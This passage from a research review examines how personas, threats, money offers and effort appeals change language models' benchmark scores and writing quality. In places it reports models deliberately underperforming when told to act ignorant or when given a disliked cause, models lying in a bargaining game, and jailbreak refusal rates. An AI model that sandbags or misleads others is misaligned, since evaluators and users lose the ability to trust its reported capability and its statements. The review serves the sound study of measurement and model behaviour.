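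Accuracy did fall significantly on eight of the 11 models when Kumar ended prompts with an order that ruled out the correct response, such as "Do not refuse to answer" on questions that had no answer. It fell whether or not the prompt also included a threat. The table shows the fall in points for five of the eight models.

| Model | Order alone | Order and threat |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.3 | 30.2 |
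| Grok 4.20 | 17.0 | 20.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.8 | 11.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.9 | 16.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 | 1.3 |

Under the order not to refuse and the threat, DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell from 100% to 15.7%, while its accuracy on comparable questions with an answer stayed the same. Kumar calls this "cognitive collapse", but the pattern suggests obedience more than a loss of ability, because a model that picks a letter after being ordered not to refuse is following the instruction, even though its answer is marked wrong.

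The table also shows that the threat tripled DeepSeek's loss and reduced Gemini's by more than a third. A threat that does nothing by itself may therefore still change how strongly a model follows another instruction in the same prompt. Kumar suggests that a threat may set off some defensive processing in Gemini, but the experiment could not test that.

Incentives can also change what a model treats as a good answer. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), models had to label facts about people, such as their occupation, using only a given text. When the text didn't say, the correct label was "cannot determine", but the models sometimes filled in a famous person's occupation from memory. They did this in 17.0% of cases under the plain prompt. Offering money for definite answers raised the figure to 29.3%, and threatening to remove the model for low accuracy raised it to 25.7%.

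The offer of money directly rewarded guessing, so the first increase is unsurprising. The threat was only about accuracy, but the facts the models had memorized about famous people were nearly always true, so a guess from memory could look like the more accurate response even though the task required evidence from the text. A plain reminder that someone else might share the famous person's name worked much better than either incentive, cutting unsupported labels from 17.0% to zero.

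## Expert, layperson and child personas

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all suggest giving a model a role, such as "You are a world-class Python developer." The idea is that descriptions of experts appear alongside better answers in the text that models learn from. Basil and colleagues' engineering persona raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score almost as much as the story about the mother with cancer did. They tested whether such roles make factual answers more accurate in general.

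### Twelve prompts and six models

The study compared a baseline prompt with no persona, eight expert personas and three personas that implied little knowledge. The experts were "world-class" in physics, chemistry, biology, engineering, law, mathematics, economics or history. The layperson had "no special training in this subject", the young child "sometimes mixes things up", and the toddler was a four-year-old "who thinks the moon is made of cheese". GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered the 198 GPQA Diamond questions and 300 MMLU-Pro questions on engineering, law and chemistry. Each model answered each question 25 times under each prompt.

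No expert persona significantly beat the baseline on GPQA Diamond. On MMLU-Pro, only one of the six models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, gained significantly from expert personas, and it did so under all five compared on that test. The other five models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash from the same family, had no significant gains. There were also nine significant losses on MMLU-Pro.

Matching the expert to the subject didn't help either. For a physics question, for example, the researchers compared a physics expert with experts in mathematics and economics. On GPQA Diamond, no matched expert did significantly better than the baseline.

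The study is better at ruling out large benefits than small ones. The two 95% intervals in its online summary extend about 6 or 7 points to either side, so it could have missed a gain of 2 or 3 points. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) reports accuracy gains of 12% to 44% across 20 models and seven tests. But its prompts combine a role with a request for step-by-step reasoning, and such a request often raises accuracy without a role.

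The low-knowledge personas did more harm. All three lowered o4-mini's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, and the toddler also lowered GPT-4o's. The toddler and the layperson lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy on MMLU-Pro. But the young child raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's GPQA score by 9.8 points (p = 0.005). This gain may be due to chance, because testing three low-knowledge personas on six models makes 18 comparisons on GPQA, and correcting for those alone would raise the p-value to 0.09.

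A model may score lower because it acts out the ignorance its role implies, refuses a question outside the role, or fails to give its answer in the required form.

### Acting out ignorance

A persona doesn't change a model's weights. A model playing a novice therefore cannot "unknow" what it has learned, a problem that *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) calls the "competence paradox". To make a novice's mistakes, the model has to avoid a method it could have used or write down a wrong result.

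In *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?*, Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to play a middle-school student who is weak at mathematics. Their prompt listed the student's difficulties, such as careless addition and counting on fingers, and asked for realistic mistakes. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. In a sample reply, the simulated student works out the father's age by adding up nines and gets 44 instead of 45.

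The table gives average accuracy on 100 school problems over three rounds. For the last column, the researchers asked each model to check whether its answer suited the role and to revise it.

| Model | No persona | Weak student | Weak student, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0% | 74.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-4o | 97.6% | 79.3% | 74.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.6% | 92.0% | 90.7% |
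| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.6% | 79.3% | 49.7% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 76.7% | 75.0% | 75.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.0% | 46.3% | 46.0% |

Without a persona, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were equally good at these problems. Anyone who saw only the weak-student scores would conclude that Claude was far worse than o1 and no better than GPT-3.5-turbo. The 25-point gap reflects how far each model followed the instruction to do badly, so the weak-student score largely measures obedience. Even o1 obeyed in part, often writing hesitant working and making mistakes that it then corrected, but its final answers stayed right.

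How closely a model follows a prompt to answer as a weak student also depends on details unrelated to mathematics. When the prompt also gave the student's race, Claude's accuracy rose from 74% to between 88% and 90% for all three races tested. In early trials, a single sentence about below-average ability had no effect on the models' answers.

Short persona descriptions still have little effect on recent models' scores. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, asked models to take a Norwegian reading test as a typical 10- or 11-year-old, and warned that the student "may not always answer correctly". Real pupils in grades 4 to 6 averaged 68.7%. GPT-5.4 scored 97.4% and Gemini 3.7 Flash 98.5%, so the persona can have lowered GPT-5.4's score by at most 2.6 points. They came closer to the pupils' results by limiting how many facts from the text the model could carry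 forward to the questions, which withheld information from the model rather than only asking it to behave as if it had less.

More capable models may follow detailed roles more closely. Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, studied simulated pupils whose prompts specified what each child knew and misunderstood. They collected moments when a pupil had shown too much knowledge, then put the same situations to several OpenAI models. More capable models generally stayed in character better, although extra reasoning didn't reliably help. The situations all came from sessions with GPT-5.3-chat, which biases the comparison against that model. If the pattern holds, a carefully written low-ability persona could lower a strong model's score more than a weak one's.

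A model can match the average score of the people it imitates and still imitate them inaccurately. *HACHIMI-II* (2026) describes simulated students that either solve a problem they were supposed to get wrong or make an error at a step where the real learner would have succeeded. A model that scores 69% on a test can therefore miss different questions from the children it is supposed to resemble.

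### Refusing a question outside the role

In the Wharton study, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to answer in an average of 10.56 of the 25 runs per question (42%) when its expert persona came from the wrong field, usually on the grounds that it lacked the relevant expertise. A model that gets 70% of questions right when it tries would score only about 40% if it refused that often.

The refusals fit the role, since an economist asked about quantum states might well say that someone else should answer. But the test then measures whether the model thinks an economist should attempt physics, rather than how well the model can do physics. An expert persona can also work like a low-knowledge one when the question is outside its field, which is a risk for anyone who uses one expert prompt for a test covering several subjects.

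Models sometimes reject the role they are given. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to complete an 18-item survey as "a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes". The model objected in all 173 recorded attempts, though it completed the survey under three other identities.

### Losing the answer letter

*LLMs on Drugs* (Doudkin, 2025) told GPT-5-mini that it was under the influence of alcohol, cannabis, cocaine or LSD. The model answered 100 multiple-choice science questions under each prompt and had to finish with "Answer:" and a letter. Accuracy was 45% with a sober control prompt and 10% with the alcohol prompt. Readers can use the published counts to separate wrong letters from missing ones.

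| Prompt | Right letter | Wrong letter | No letter | Accuracy when a letter was present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober control | 45 | 34 | 21 | 57% |
| Cannabis | 30 | 32 | 38 | 48% |
| Cocaine | 21 | 24 | 55 | 47% |
| LSD | 19 | 28 | 53 | 40% |
| Alcohol | 10 | 30 | 60 | 25% |

The alcohol prompt produced 39 more replies without a letter than the control, and four fewer wrong letters. If those 39 replies would have been right as often as the control's complete replies (57%), missing letters would account for about 22 points of the 35-point drop. The other 13 would come from worse answers among the replies with a letter. Missing letters could explain more of the drop if the lost replies were mostly on easy questions, and Doudkin found that the model often began reasoning correctly without ever choosing an option.

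Marking errors may also explain part of the remainder. The marking program could accept the first option letter it found, so a rambling reply that mentioned option A before choosing C might have counted as A.

Even the control lost 21 answers, which suggests that Doudkin's limit of 300 tokens per reply was too low. A model that reasons before answering can use up the 300 tokens before it gives the letter, and a talkative persona makes this more likely. Rerunning the alcohol prompt with a much higher limit would show how much of the drop remains.

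### Should an expert do at least as well as no persona?

Most persona experiments report what happened without saying what ought to happen. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, proposed three standards:

- An expert in the subject of a task should do at least as well as the model does with no persona.
- Irrelevant details, such as a name or favourite colour, should make no difference.
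- Relevant details, such as education, should change performance in the expected direction.

They tested nine open models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The expert persona met the first standard on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. Llama 3.1 70B did best. It never did significantly worse with an expert persona written for the individual question, and it improved on 37% of tasks when the expertise was moderately specific, such as ancient history rather than history. When the expertise was very narrow, Gemma 2 27B did significantly worse on 22% of tasks and better on half as many.

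These pass rates are somewhat generous, because any difference that wasn't statistically significant counted as a pass. Some tasks had only a few hundred questions, so an expert persona could lower the score by a few points and still pass.

Irrelevant details harmed accuracy more than expertise did. Telling a model its name or favourite colour significantly changed accuracy on 14% to 59% of tasks, usually for the worse, and the largest drops were almost 30 points. These figures use the worst of 12 names or six colours for each task, which exaggerates the problem. With 12 independent comparisons, chance alone would produce at least one significant loss about a quarter of the time, which is too rarely to explain a rate of 59%. In a separate regression, irrelevant personas also lowered accuracy on average.

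Under the standard for relevant details, a lower score counts as a success if the persona has little education. This is sensible for simulating a student but wrong for measuring capability. The effect was small, at about 0.7 points per level of education.

### A loss of accuracy with the right expert

Expert personas fall short of their standard more often in Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*. In the paper's main comparison on MMLU, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a minimal one, such as "You are a mathematician", and to 66.3% with a persona description of about 150 tokens.

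This loss of accuracy is hard to explain by the model pretending to be ignorant, refusing to answer or leaving out the answer letter. Most of the personas were experts, and the researchers didn't mark written replies. They counted whichever of A, B, C and D the model gave the highest probability as its answer. Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona puts the model into an instruction-following mode that interferes with recalling facts, but they didn't test this directly.

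Their results for individual models point to other possibilities. The default in this table is whatever system prompt the developer supplies, if any.

| Model | Default | Empty system prompt | Average of 12 personas | Persona matched to subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 71.3% | 66.9% | 69.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | – | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 64.0% | 49.1% | 46.3% |
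| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1% | 51.0% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 51.5% | 35.1% | 34.4% |

The test has 14,042 questions, so chance explains very little of this. A matched persona lowered accuracy on every model and was sometimes no better than the average persona, which suggests that the expertise hardly mattered. Emptying Llama's system prompt without adding a persona lowered its score by 4.4 points, so part of its loss with a persona may come from removing the default text.

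Llama's largest drop also looks strange. It scored 21.8% on social science, below the 25% expected from guessing, but 68.0% on miscellaneous subjects. Both groups used a "helpful assistant" persona because the researchers had no matching expert. A model that had lost access to its knowledge should score near 25%, and it is hard to see why the same persona would lower the score so much in one group but not the other. Llama may have strongly favoured one answer letter, and counting how often it chose each letter would show whether this happened.

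All the models in the table are small by current standards, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026) found that personas affected reasoning test results most at 7 billion parameters and much less at 14 billion, but had a large effect on instruction following at every size. The MMLU losses may therefore not occur in the strongest models, but changes in behaviour probably do.

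"Alignment" in the paper's title means matching what users and developers want in format, tone and safety. The clearest gain was in safety. On JailbreakBench, a set of prompts that try to trick models into complying with harmful requests, a long "safety monitor" persona raised the refusal rate from 53.2% to 70.9% (14 more refusals out of 79). The persona included instructions to look for risks and hold firm boundaries, so the gain again shows a model following its assigned role. Expert personas also improved ratings for writing, role-play and extracting information, but these differences are uncertain because each category had only ten questions.

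### What a role adds to open-ended work

People often give a model a role because they want a certain kind of answer. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) took about 1,340 tasks from real conversations in which users had done this. They ran each task with and without the role, leaving the rest of the request unchanged, and used a simulated user to continue the conversation.

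One task asked for a framework and Python code to predict sepsis in patients with brain or spinal cord injuries. Without a role, the model described a generic prediction program. When the prompt included the words "as a data scientist", the model dealt with the shortage of positive cases in the data and warned that giving large amounts of fluid, a standard treatment for sepsis, can be dangerous after a brain injury.

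The researchers used another model to score expert depth and completeness from 1 to 5. They also added rules that a program could check, such as a word count, a forbidden word or a fixed closing phrase. The table shows results for four of the eight models, first without the role and then with it.

| Model | Expert depth | Completeness | Replies following every rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 3.24 → 4.20 | 3.78 → 4.58 | 84.5% → 55.6% |
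| GPT-5.4 | 3.45 → 3.83 | 3.89 → 4.40 | 78.4% → 58.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.28 → 3.80 | 4.16 → 4.35 | 89.4% → 60.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.26 → 3.25 | 4.05 → 3.82 | 74.9% → 58.0% |

Most models gave deeper and more complete answers when given a role, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not. The gains remained after the researchers accounted for longer replies, and judges from three other companies agreed on their direction. All eight models followed the rules 17 to 30 points less often in a role. Compliance fell more for rules about the reply's content than for rules about its outer structure. An automatically marked test would detect this drop but not the extra depth. Replies in a role also contained more unsupported details, such as invented statistics, mostly because they were longer.

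Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, found a similar trade-off on 1,140 questions with GPT-4o mini. A simple expert prompt raised the rating for depth from 3.64 to 3.82 out of 5 and lowered the rating for clarity from 4.90 to 4.72, while accuracy stayed at 4.05. The expert prompt slightly improved answers when the user wanted advice and made them worse when the user wanted an explanation, such as how raising interest rates brings down inflation. Explanations were often better without the terminology that the prompt added.

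A role can also change accuracy by changing which answer a model favours. *The Persona Paradox* (Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) asked five medical models whether patients should stay at home, see a primary-care doctor or go to an emergency department. Telling the models that they worked in an emergency department raised accuracy on emergency cases by about 20 points and lowered it on routine cases by about 10. A model that sent more patients to hospital would produce the same pattern without any better medical judgement. The persona will therefore seem to improve a model's judgement on a test made up mostly of emergencies and to worsen it on one made up mostly of routine complaints.

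### Personas in a capability baseline

An expert persona, like a toddler persona, is an instruction to play a role. It can't give the model facts it never learned, but it may lead the model to write fuller working or check its answer. It can also lead the model to refuse, ignore the answer format or favour the answer such an expert would usually give. A score under any persona therefore depends partly on how the model responds to the role, and equally capable models differ in this. This is a good reason to leave personas out of the prompt used for the standard score.

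The results for Gemini 2.0 Flash justify trying an expert persona, among other prompts, when the goal is the best attainable score. For a human-matched score, "you are a human participant" carries the same risk as other roles, because a model might imitate human mistakes or reject the claim. This may explain GPT-5.2's low scores on distorted text in the Bergamo experiment. Personas are most useful when the role is the object of study, as in the economic games, where they changed how models divided money.

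A chat model has a persona even when the prompt doesn't assign one, because developers train it to behave as a helpful assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found that this default persona corresponds to a direction in a model's internal activity. Some prompts and long conversations can push the model away from the assistant persona. A bare prompt therefore measures the model as its developer's assistant, which is also how most people use it.

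The system prompt can add to that character without the tester noticing. Qwen2.5's default prompt describes the model as "a helpful assistant", and the Wharton baseline describes every model as a "very intelligent" assistant, even when the persona is a toddler. Llama lost 4.4 points with an empty system prompt, so the choice of system prompt can matter as much as many of the personas under test. Abdullahi and colleagues handled this well by including both an unmodified prompt and a "helpful assistant" prompt as controls. Testers who can run only one control should say whether they used the developer's default, an empty system prompt or their own text.

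## Whether models try harder when given a reason

Belotti and colleagues argue that promising $0.50 per correct answer left average accuracy unchanged because a language model, unlike a person, has "no effort margin to adjust". In their view, every query starts a computing process that depends on the model's design, and mentioning money in the prompt doesn't alter that process, so the model always makes its maximum effort.

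The argument is roughly right about a single token but wrong about a whole answer. A model does a similar amount of computing for each token however the prompt is worded, but the prompt affects which tokens it writes and when it stops. A model that goes through a table row by row to count the zeros does much more computing than one that gives a total straight away. The closest thing to effort in a language model is therefore the amount of text it produces, including hidden reasoning.

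Some reasoning models have a setting for how much effort they put in. Belotti and colleagues set it to "high" where they could, which let those models spend up to 80% of the 2,048-token limit on reasoning. *e1* (2025) describes a method for training a model to follow an effort level given in the prompt. After the training, higher levels generally led to more tokens and higher accuracy. This doesn't show that a model without such training would reason for longer if offered money. But wording can also change how much an ordinary model writes. In the step-by-step test of tone, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite wrote almost twice as much under the polite prompt as under the neutral one, with no gain in accuracy.

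### Three explanations and what they predict

A null result for money fits more than one explanation, so it helps to ask what else each would lead us to expect.

| Explanation | Direct appeal for effort | Promised reward | Telling the model that the task is pointless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording can't change how much work a model does | No change in length or quality | No change | No change |
| Wording can change it, but promised rewards don't | Longer or better answers | No change | Shorter or worse answers |
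| Models work harder for outcomes they prefer | Longer or better answers | Longer or better answers, especially for preferred outcomes | Shorter or worse answers |

The Bergamo experiment tested only the promised reward and measured only accuracy. The researchers recorded how many tokens each answer used but published the totals only for T0, the control. Comparing the totals for T1, which denied any pay, and T2, which promised it, would show whether the promise changed how much the model reasoned without changing the score.

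### Finding out what a model prefers

Money is a poor test of the third explanation because a model may have no preference for money. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) measured which outcomes each of seven models favoured, then offered those outcomes as rewards. The models included GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5.

Each model repeatedly chose between two outcomes of the same type: saving people of various religions from death, saving people of various nationalities, saving animals, or enacting political policies. For example, a model might choose between saving 60 giant pandas and saving one cockroach. The researchers put every pair to the model in both orders, in case it favoured whichever option came first.

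They then fitted a Thurstonian model, a standard way of turning choices into a scale. It gives each outcome *i* an average value *u<sub>i</sub>*, called its utility, and assumes that the value varies somewhat from one choice to the next, with standard deviation *σ<sub>i</sub>*. The probability of choosing outcome *i* over outcome *j* is then

Φ((*u<sub>i</sub>* − *u<sub>j</sub>*) / √(*σ<sub>i</sub>*² + *σ<sub>j</sub>*²)),

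where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two utilities differ by 2 and both standard deviations are 1, the model should choose the better outcome about 92% of the time.

To check the fit, Zhou and Ackerman held back 5% of the pairs and used the utilities to predict the models' choices on them. The predictions were right 94.4% of the time on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and type of outcome. The choices were also sensible in simple ways. Models almost always preferred saving more members of the same group to fewer, and all seven put saving 60 people at the top of the animal list and saving one cockroach near the bottom.

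*do llms have desires*, Ackerman's account of the work on the forum LessWrong, reports some more troubling preferences, such as models valuing people from sub-Saharan African countries much more than people from Western Europe. If such preferences also affected a model's performance, its users could get better or worse results depending on who stood to benefit.

### Writing for a preferred outcome

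The researchers chose four writing tasks: persuasive essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports, and Chinese-to-English translations. The prompt presented each task as a competition and told the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if judges picked its work as the best.

Each model wrote two versions of every piece. The prompts were identical except for the outcome, which came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. DeepSeek V3.2 might write the same essay once to save 60 giraffes and once to save one jellyfish. There were 75 pairs for each combination of model, task and type of outcome, or 8,400 in total.

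Three other models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5 mini) then judged which version was better. They saw the task and the two texts but not the promised outcomes. They judged each pair in both orders, and the majority decided. The percentages exclude ties.

They ran three further comparisons with the same tasks and judging method. The first compared prompts that ended with a direct appeal for effort with prompts that didn't. The second compared prompts ending with "You are a world-class essayist" (or translator, and so on) with prompts ending with "You are a skilled essayist". The third compared a harmful cause, such as research into biological weapons, with a competition that had no sponsor or cause. The table shows how often the first-named version won.

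| Comparison | Essays | Grant abstracts | Incident reports | Translations | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% | 51.2% |
| Effort appeal against no appeal | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% | 76.8% |
| "World-class" against "skilled" | 74.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 54.4% | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause against no cause | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% | 40.5% |

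Preferred outcomes made almost no difference. They won 51.2% of the pairs that had a winner, with a 95% interval of 48.7% to 53.6%, which includes the 50% expected if the outcome had no effect. The advantage is even smaller when ties are counted. Out of 100 pairs, roughly 24 went to the preferred outcome, 22 went to the dispreferred one, and 54 were ties.

None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear advantage for preferred outcomes, but this is weaker evidence than the average. Each combination had about 140 decided pairs, and after correction for 28 tests, the preferred outcome had to win about 64% of them to show a clear advantage. The tests would usually have missed a true win rate of 55% for one model on one task.

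Zhou and Ackerman tested several other ways to explain the null result. If the rewards had been too weak, larger differences in utility should have led to more wins, but they found no reliable trend. Letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference either. The models also hadn't reached the limit of their ability, because work written for a preferred outcome was no better than work from the baseline prompt in the effort comparison, and the effort appeal easily beat that baseline. (The baseline offered funding for care at a children's hospital, which is itself an attractive outcome, but preferred outcomes also failed to beat a competition with nothing at stake.)

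Other experiments have found gaps between what models choose and what they do. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, tested five leading models at the UK's AI Security Institute. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, the models' preferences matched their donation advice and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models gave more weight to a partner's payoff and the environment in one-off choices than their moves in strategic games implied. A preference that a model shows when choosing between two options may therefore be a poor predictor of what it will do in another setting.

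### The effort appeal as a positive control

The null result would be hard to interpret without the effort appeal. If no prompt had changed the judges' verdicts, the writing tasks might have left no room for improvement, or the judges might have been unable to tell good work from mediocre. The appeal told the model to "use the maximum care and effort available to you" and not to settle for adequate work. It produced a clear improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, which ruled out both explanations. The other three combinations were all translations.

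The Bergamo experiment had no positive control. Adding the same appeal to T0 could provide one if it raised accuracy on a task such as counting zeros.

Zhou and Ackerman tested their effort appeal on four tasks they had picked because an earlier, similar appeal had improved the results on them. Its success in 25 of 28 combinations is therefore not an estimate of how often such appeals improve writing in general. The appeal is also an instruction rather than a reason to try harder, and a model can follow an instruction to write a stronger essay without any tendency to work harder for a promised reward.

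The harmful causes partly fill this gap, because they appeared in the same place in the prompt as the preferred outcomes and in some cases clearly changed the work. After the researchers removed refusals, the remaining texts were still worse than those written with no cause at stake, and the essays, grant abstracts and incident reports were on average 15 to 25 words shorter. The experiment did not include a promised outcome that is known to improve work. Models can also score below their ability when given a reason to, so finding that rewards have no effect does not show that reasons to do badly have none.

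A similar effect may explain one exception in the main comparison. Among the 10% of pairs with the largest difference in utility, the preferred outcome won 57.3% of the time. According to *do llms have desires*, this advantage came entirely from the political policies and seems to reflect worse work for disliked policies, since work for liked policies was no better than work with no outcome attached.

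A reader of that post suggested the models could probably tell the sponsor was fictional. Ackerman replied that harmful causes had an effect in the same kind of prompt, and that the models' written reasoning rarely showed suspicion. The first point only partly answers the objection, because a model could treat both offers as fictional and still write a worse essay when the prompt mentions biological weapons. Safety training may affect how it handles the topic whether or not the threat is real.

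### Whether the longer essays were better

Effort appeals made essays 17 words longer on average, grant abstracts 14 words longer and incident reports 66 words longer. The judges tended to prefer longer texts, so some of the wins may reflect length alone. Preferred outcomes added 0.3 words to essays, 4.7 to grant abstracts and 1.6 to incident reports. Of these increases, only the one for grant abstracts has an interval that excludes zero, and preferred outcomes also did best on that task. The effect did not survive correction for multiple comparisons, but grant abstracts would be the natural place to look for a small effect of preferences.

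The effort appeal seems to improve the texts in ways that length doesn't fully explain. A fourth model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared samples of the texts on specific qualities without being shown which prompt had produced them. After adjusting for length, Zhou and Ackerman found that the appeal led to deeper arguments in essays, more concrete recommended actions in incident reports and more fluent translations.

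The appeal also increased the number of rare words, by about ten per 1,000 words in the essays, and the judges, all language models, tended to prefer texts with more of them. Language models may favor elaborate prose, and a human reader might find the same essay pompous, so the result shows only that the appeal changed the writing in ways that other models rate highly. Asking people to judge a few hundred of the same pairs would show whether they agree.

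### Money, encouragement and pointless tasks

Nahum and colleagues, in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, tested discouragement as well as encouragement. They gave five older models 1,305 short tasks, ranging from writing code and stories to counting to a billion, once with no prefix and once with each of ten prefixes. GPT-4o scored the replies from 1 to 7 on seven qualities, and the researchers averaged these scores into a performance score. The table shows averages across the five models for six of the prefixes.

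| Prefix | Judged performance | Tokens per reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.41 | 541 |
| Encouragement | 5.34 | 521 |
| Reward of $1,000 | 5.22 | 523 |
| Threatened loss of money | 5.18 | 569 |
| Task called futile | 5.16 | 465 |
| Task called meaningless | 5.00 | 381 |
| Threatened punishment | 4.87 | 411 |

Calling a task meaningless shortened the average reply by 30%, and calling it futile shortened it by 14%. Judged performance also fell. The text of a prompt can therefore change how much work a model does, at least for open-ended tasks. But the futility prefix included the words "there is no point in trying hard", which is close to an instruction to do less. Obedience could explain the shorter replies, as it could the better essays in Zhou and Ackerman's effort comparison.

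The results for money and encouragement differed between models. When promised $1,000, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote 9% more and GPT-4o wrote 10% less. When GPT-4o graded the replies, it gave some of them higher marks for apparent effort but not higher marks overall. Only one of the 50 combinations of model and prefix had a significantly higher performance score than no prefix. That was Gemini 2.0 Flash when told about a competition, and it gained only 0.07 points on the seven-point scale.

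Nahum and colleagues take the results as a sign that something like human motivation organises the models' behaviour. The averages don't fit this well. Threatening punishment was supposed to motivate the models, but it lowered performance more than calling the task meaningless did. The $1,000 reward lowered performance by 0.19 points, not much less than the 0.25 points lost from calling the task futile. As in the tests of tone, there was no irrelevant prefix for comparison, so part of each loss may have nothing to do with motivation.

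The same experiment offers separate evidence that a model's choices don't predict its effort. When the researchers let models choose between two tasks, one with $1,000 attached, the models picked the paid task 81% of the time, compared with 50% for a randomly selected task with no money attached. They also rated themselves as more motivated when offered money. Yet the offer didn't improve their work, just as tips didn't improve accuracy on average in the Wharton tests. Models learn from text in which people take the better-paid job, so a model can reproduce that choice without the extra work that pay often produces in people.

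Models tended to give better replies on tasks they rated as more motivating, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.41. But this compares different tasks, some of which asked for physical actions that no language model can perform. A model's rating of its motivation may be a prediction of how well it will do, as Ackerman points out in reply to a comment on *do llms have desires*. Zhou and Ackerman avoided this problem by keeping the task the same and changing only the reward.

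Threatening a loss of money made replies longer for four of the five models but raised judged performance for none of them. This also gives some reassurance that GPT-4o did not simply give every longer reply a higher score.

### Incentives that change the best move

An incentive in a prompt can change which action is best, as well as give the model a reason to try harder. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) varied incentives in six simulated settings with six models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They measured how often the models misled others, so their results concern behaviour rather than accuracy.

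In the bargaining game, two players divide 100 tokens in proportion to how much each claims to value them. If both value the tokens at 20 and say so, each gets 50. If one claims 60 instead, that player gets 75. The researchers added a penalty for exaggeration of 0, 80 or 250. At 250, lying could never leave a player better off, and the five reasoning models almost stopped lying, while Llama 3.3 70B, the only model without built-in reasoning, barely changed.

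In four other settings, the incentive only restated or enlarged a goal that the model already had. In one, an email assistant was told that its performance score depended on how much of the user's attention went to core work. Zaman and colleagues measured the effect of incentives as a slope, the average change in misleading behaviour from one incentive level to the next, ignoring direction. The slopes were 0.250 for bargaining and 0.181 for a committee in which one member's candidate could win or lose. In the four settings with verbal incentives, they ranged from 0.010 to 0.079. Zaman and colleagues conclude that verbal incentives do nothing unless they are part of the task's structure.

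That is too strong for two of the models. The average slope in the email setting was 0.079, but it was 0.203 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.187 for Grok 4, and 0.042 or less for the other four. The researchers also warn that the size of a slope can't be compared directly between settings, because each setting used its own measure of misleading behaviour. The gap between the two groups of incentives is therefore suggestive, and the sharp drop in lying within the bargaining game is better evidence that incentives can work.

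The penalty in that game was no more real than the Bergamo bonus, since nobody took anything from the models. It mattered because honesty earned more with the penalty in place, which a model can find by reasoning through the numbers. Promising $0.50 for adding three numbers doesn't change the best reply, which is the correct sum with or without the bonus. To find an effect of incentives on arithmetic, researchers could penalize wrong answers and let the model skip questions. The incentive should then affect how often the model answers, even if it doesn't make the model any better at adding.

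### When there is only one right answer

The results on writing don't necessarily apply to tests of accuracy, because extra effort can nearly always make an essay longer or more polished but can't improve a sum that is already correct. The evidence from accuracy tests is more favourable to Belotti and colleagues.

Before settling on writing tasks, the researchers tried a strong appeal on GPQA, AIME 2024 (a mathematics competition) and LiveCodeBench (a set of programming problems). The prompt called the model world-class, said its professional reputation was at stake and asked for its absolute best effort. According to *do llms have desires*, scores did not improve on any of the three. Ackerman attributes this to models already doing their best on such tests by default.

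Offering models an outcome they preferred made no reliable difference on these tests either. On LiveCodeBench, models solved 57.7% of problems for a preferred outcome, 59.5% for a dispreferred one and 57.3% with no incentive. But the effort appeal had also failed, so these tests, like the Bergamo experiment, had no working positive control.

Models don't always do their best when a task has several steps. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks in a text simulation. The models could measure each block as often as they liked, but the measurements were noisy. For an 8 cm block, a single measurement would typically be off by 0.8 cm, and the average of 16 by 0.2 cm. Counting the measurements therefore shows a model's effort directly, without any judge.

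The researchers first tested how accurately each model could measure a block when that was the whole task. From those errors, they simulated how tall its towers would be if it measured just as carefully while building. They then calculated

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its skills − random result).

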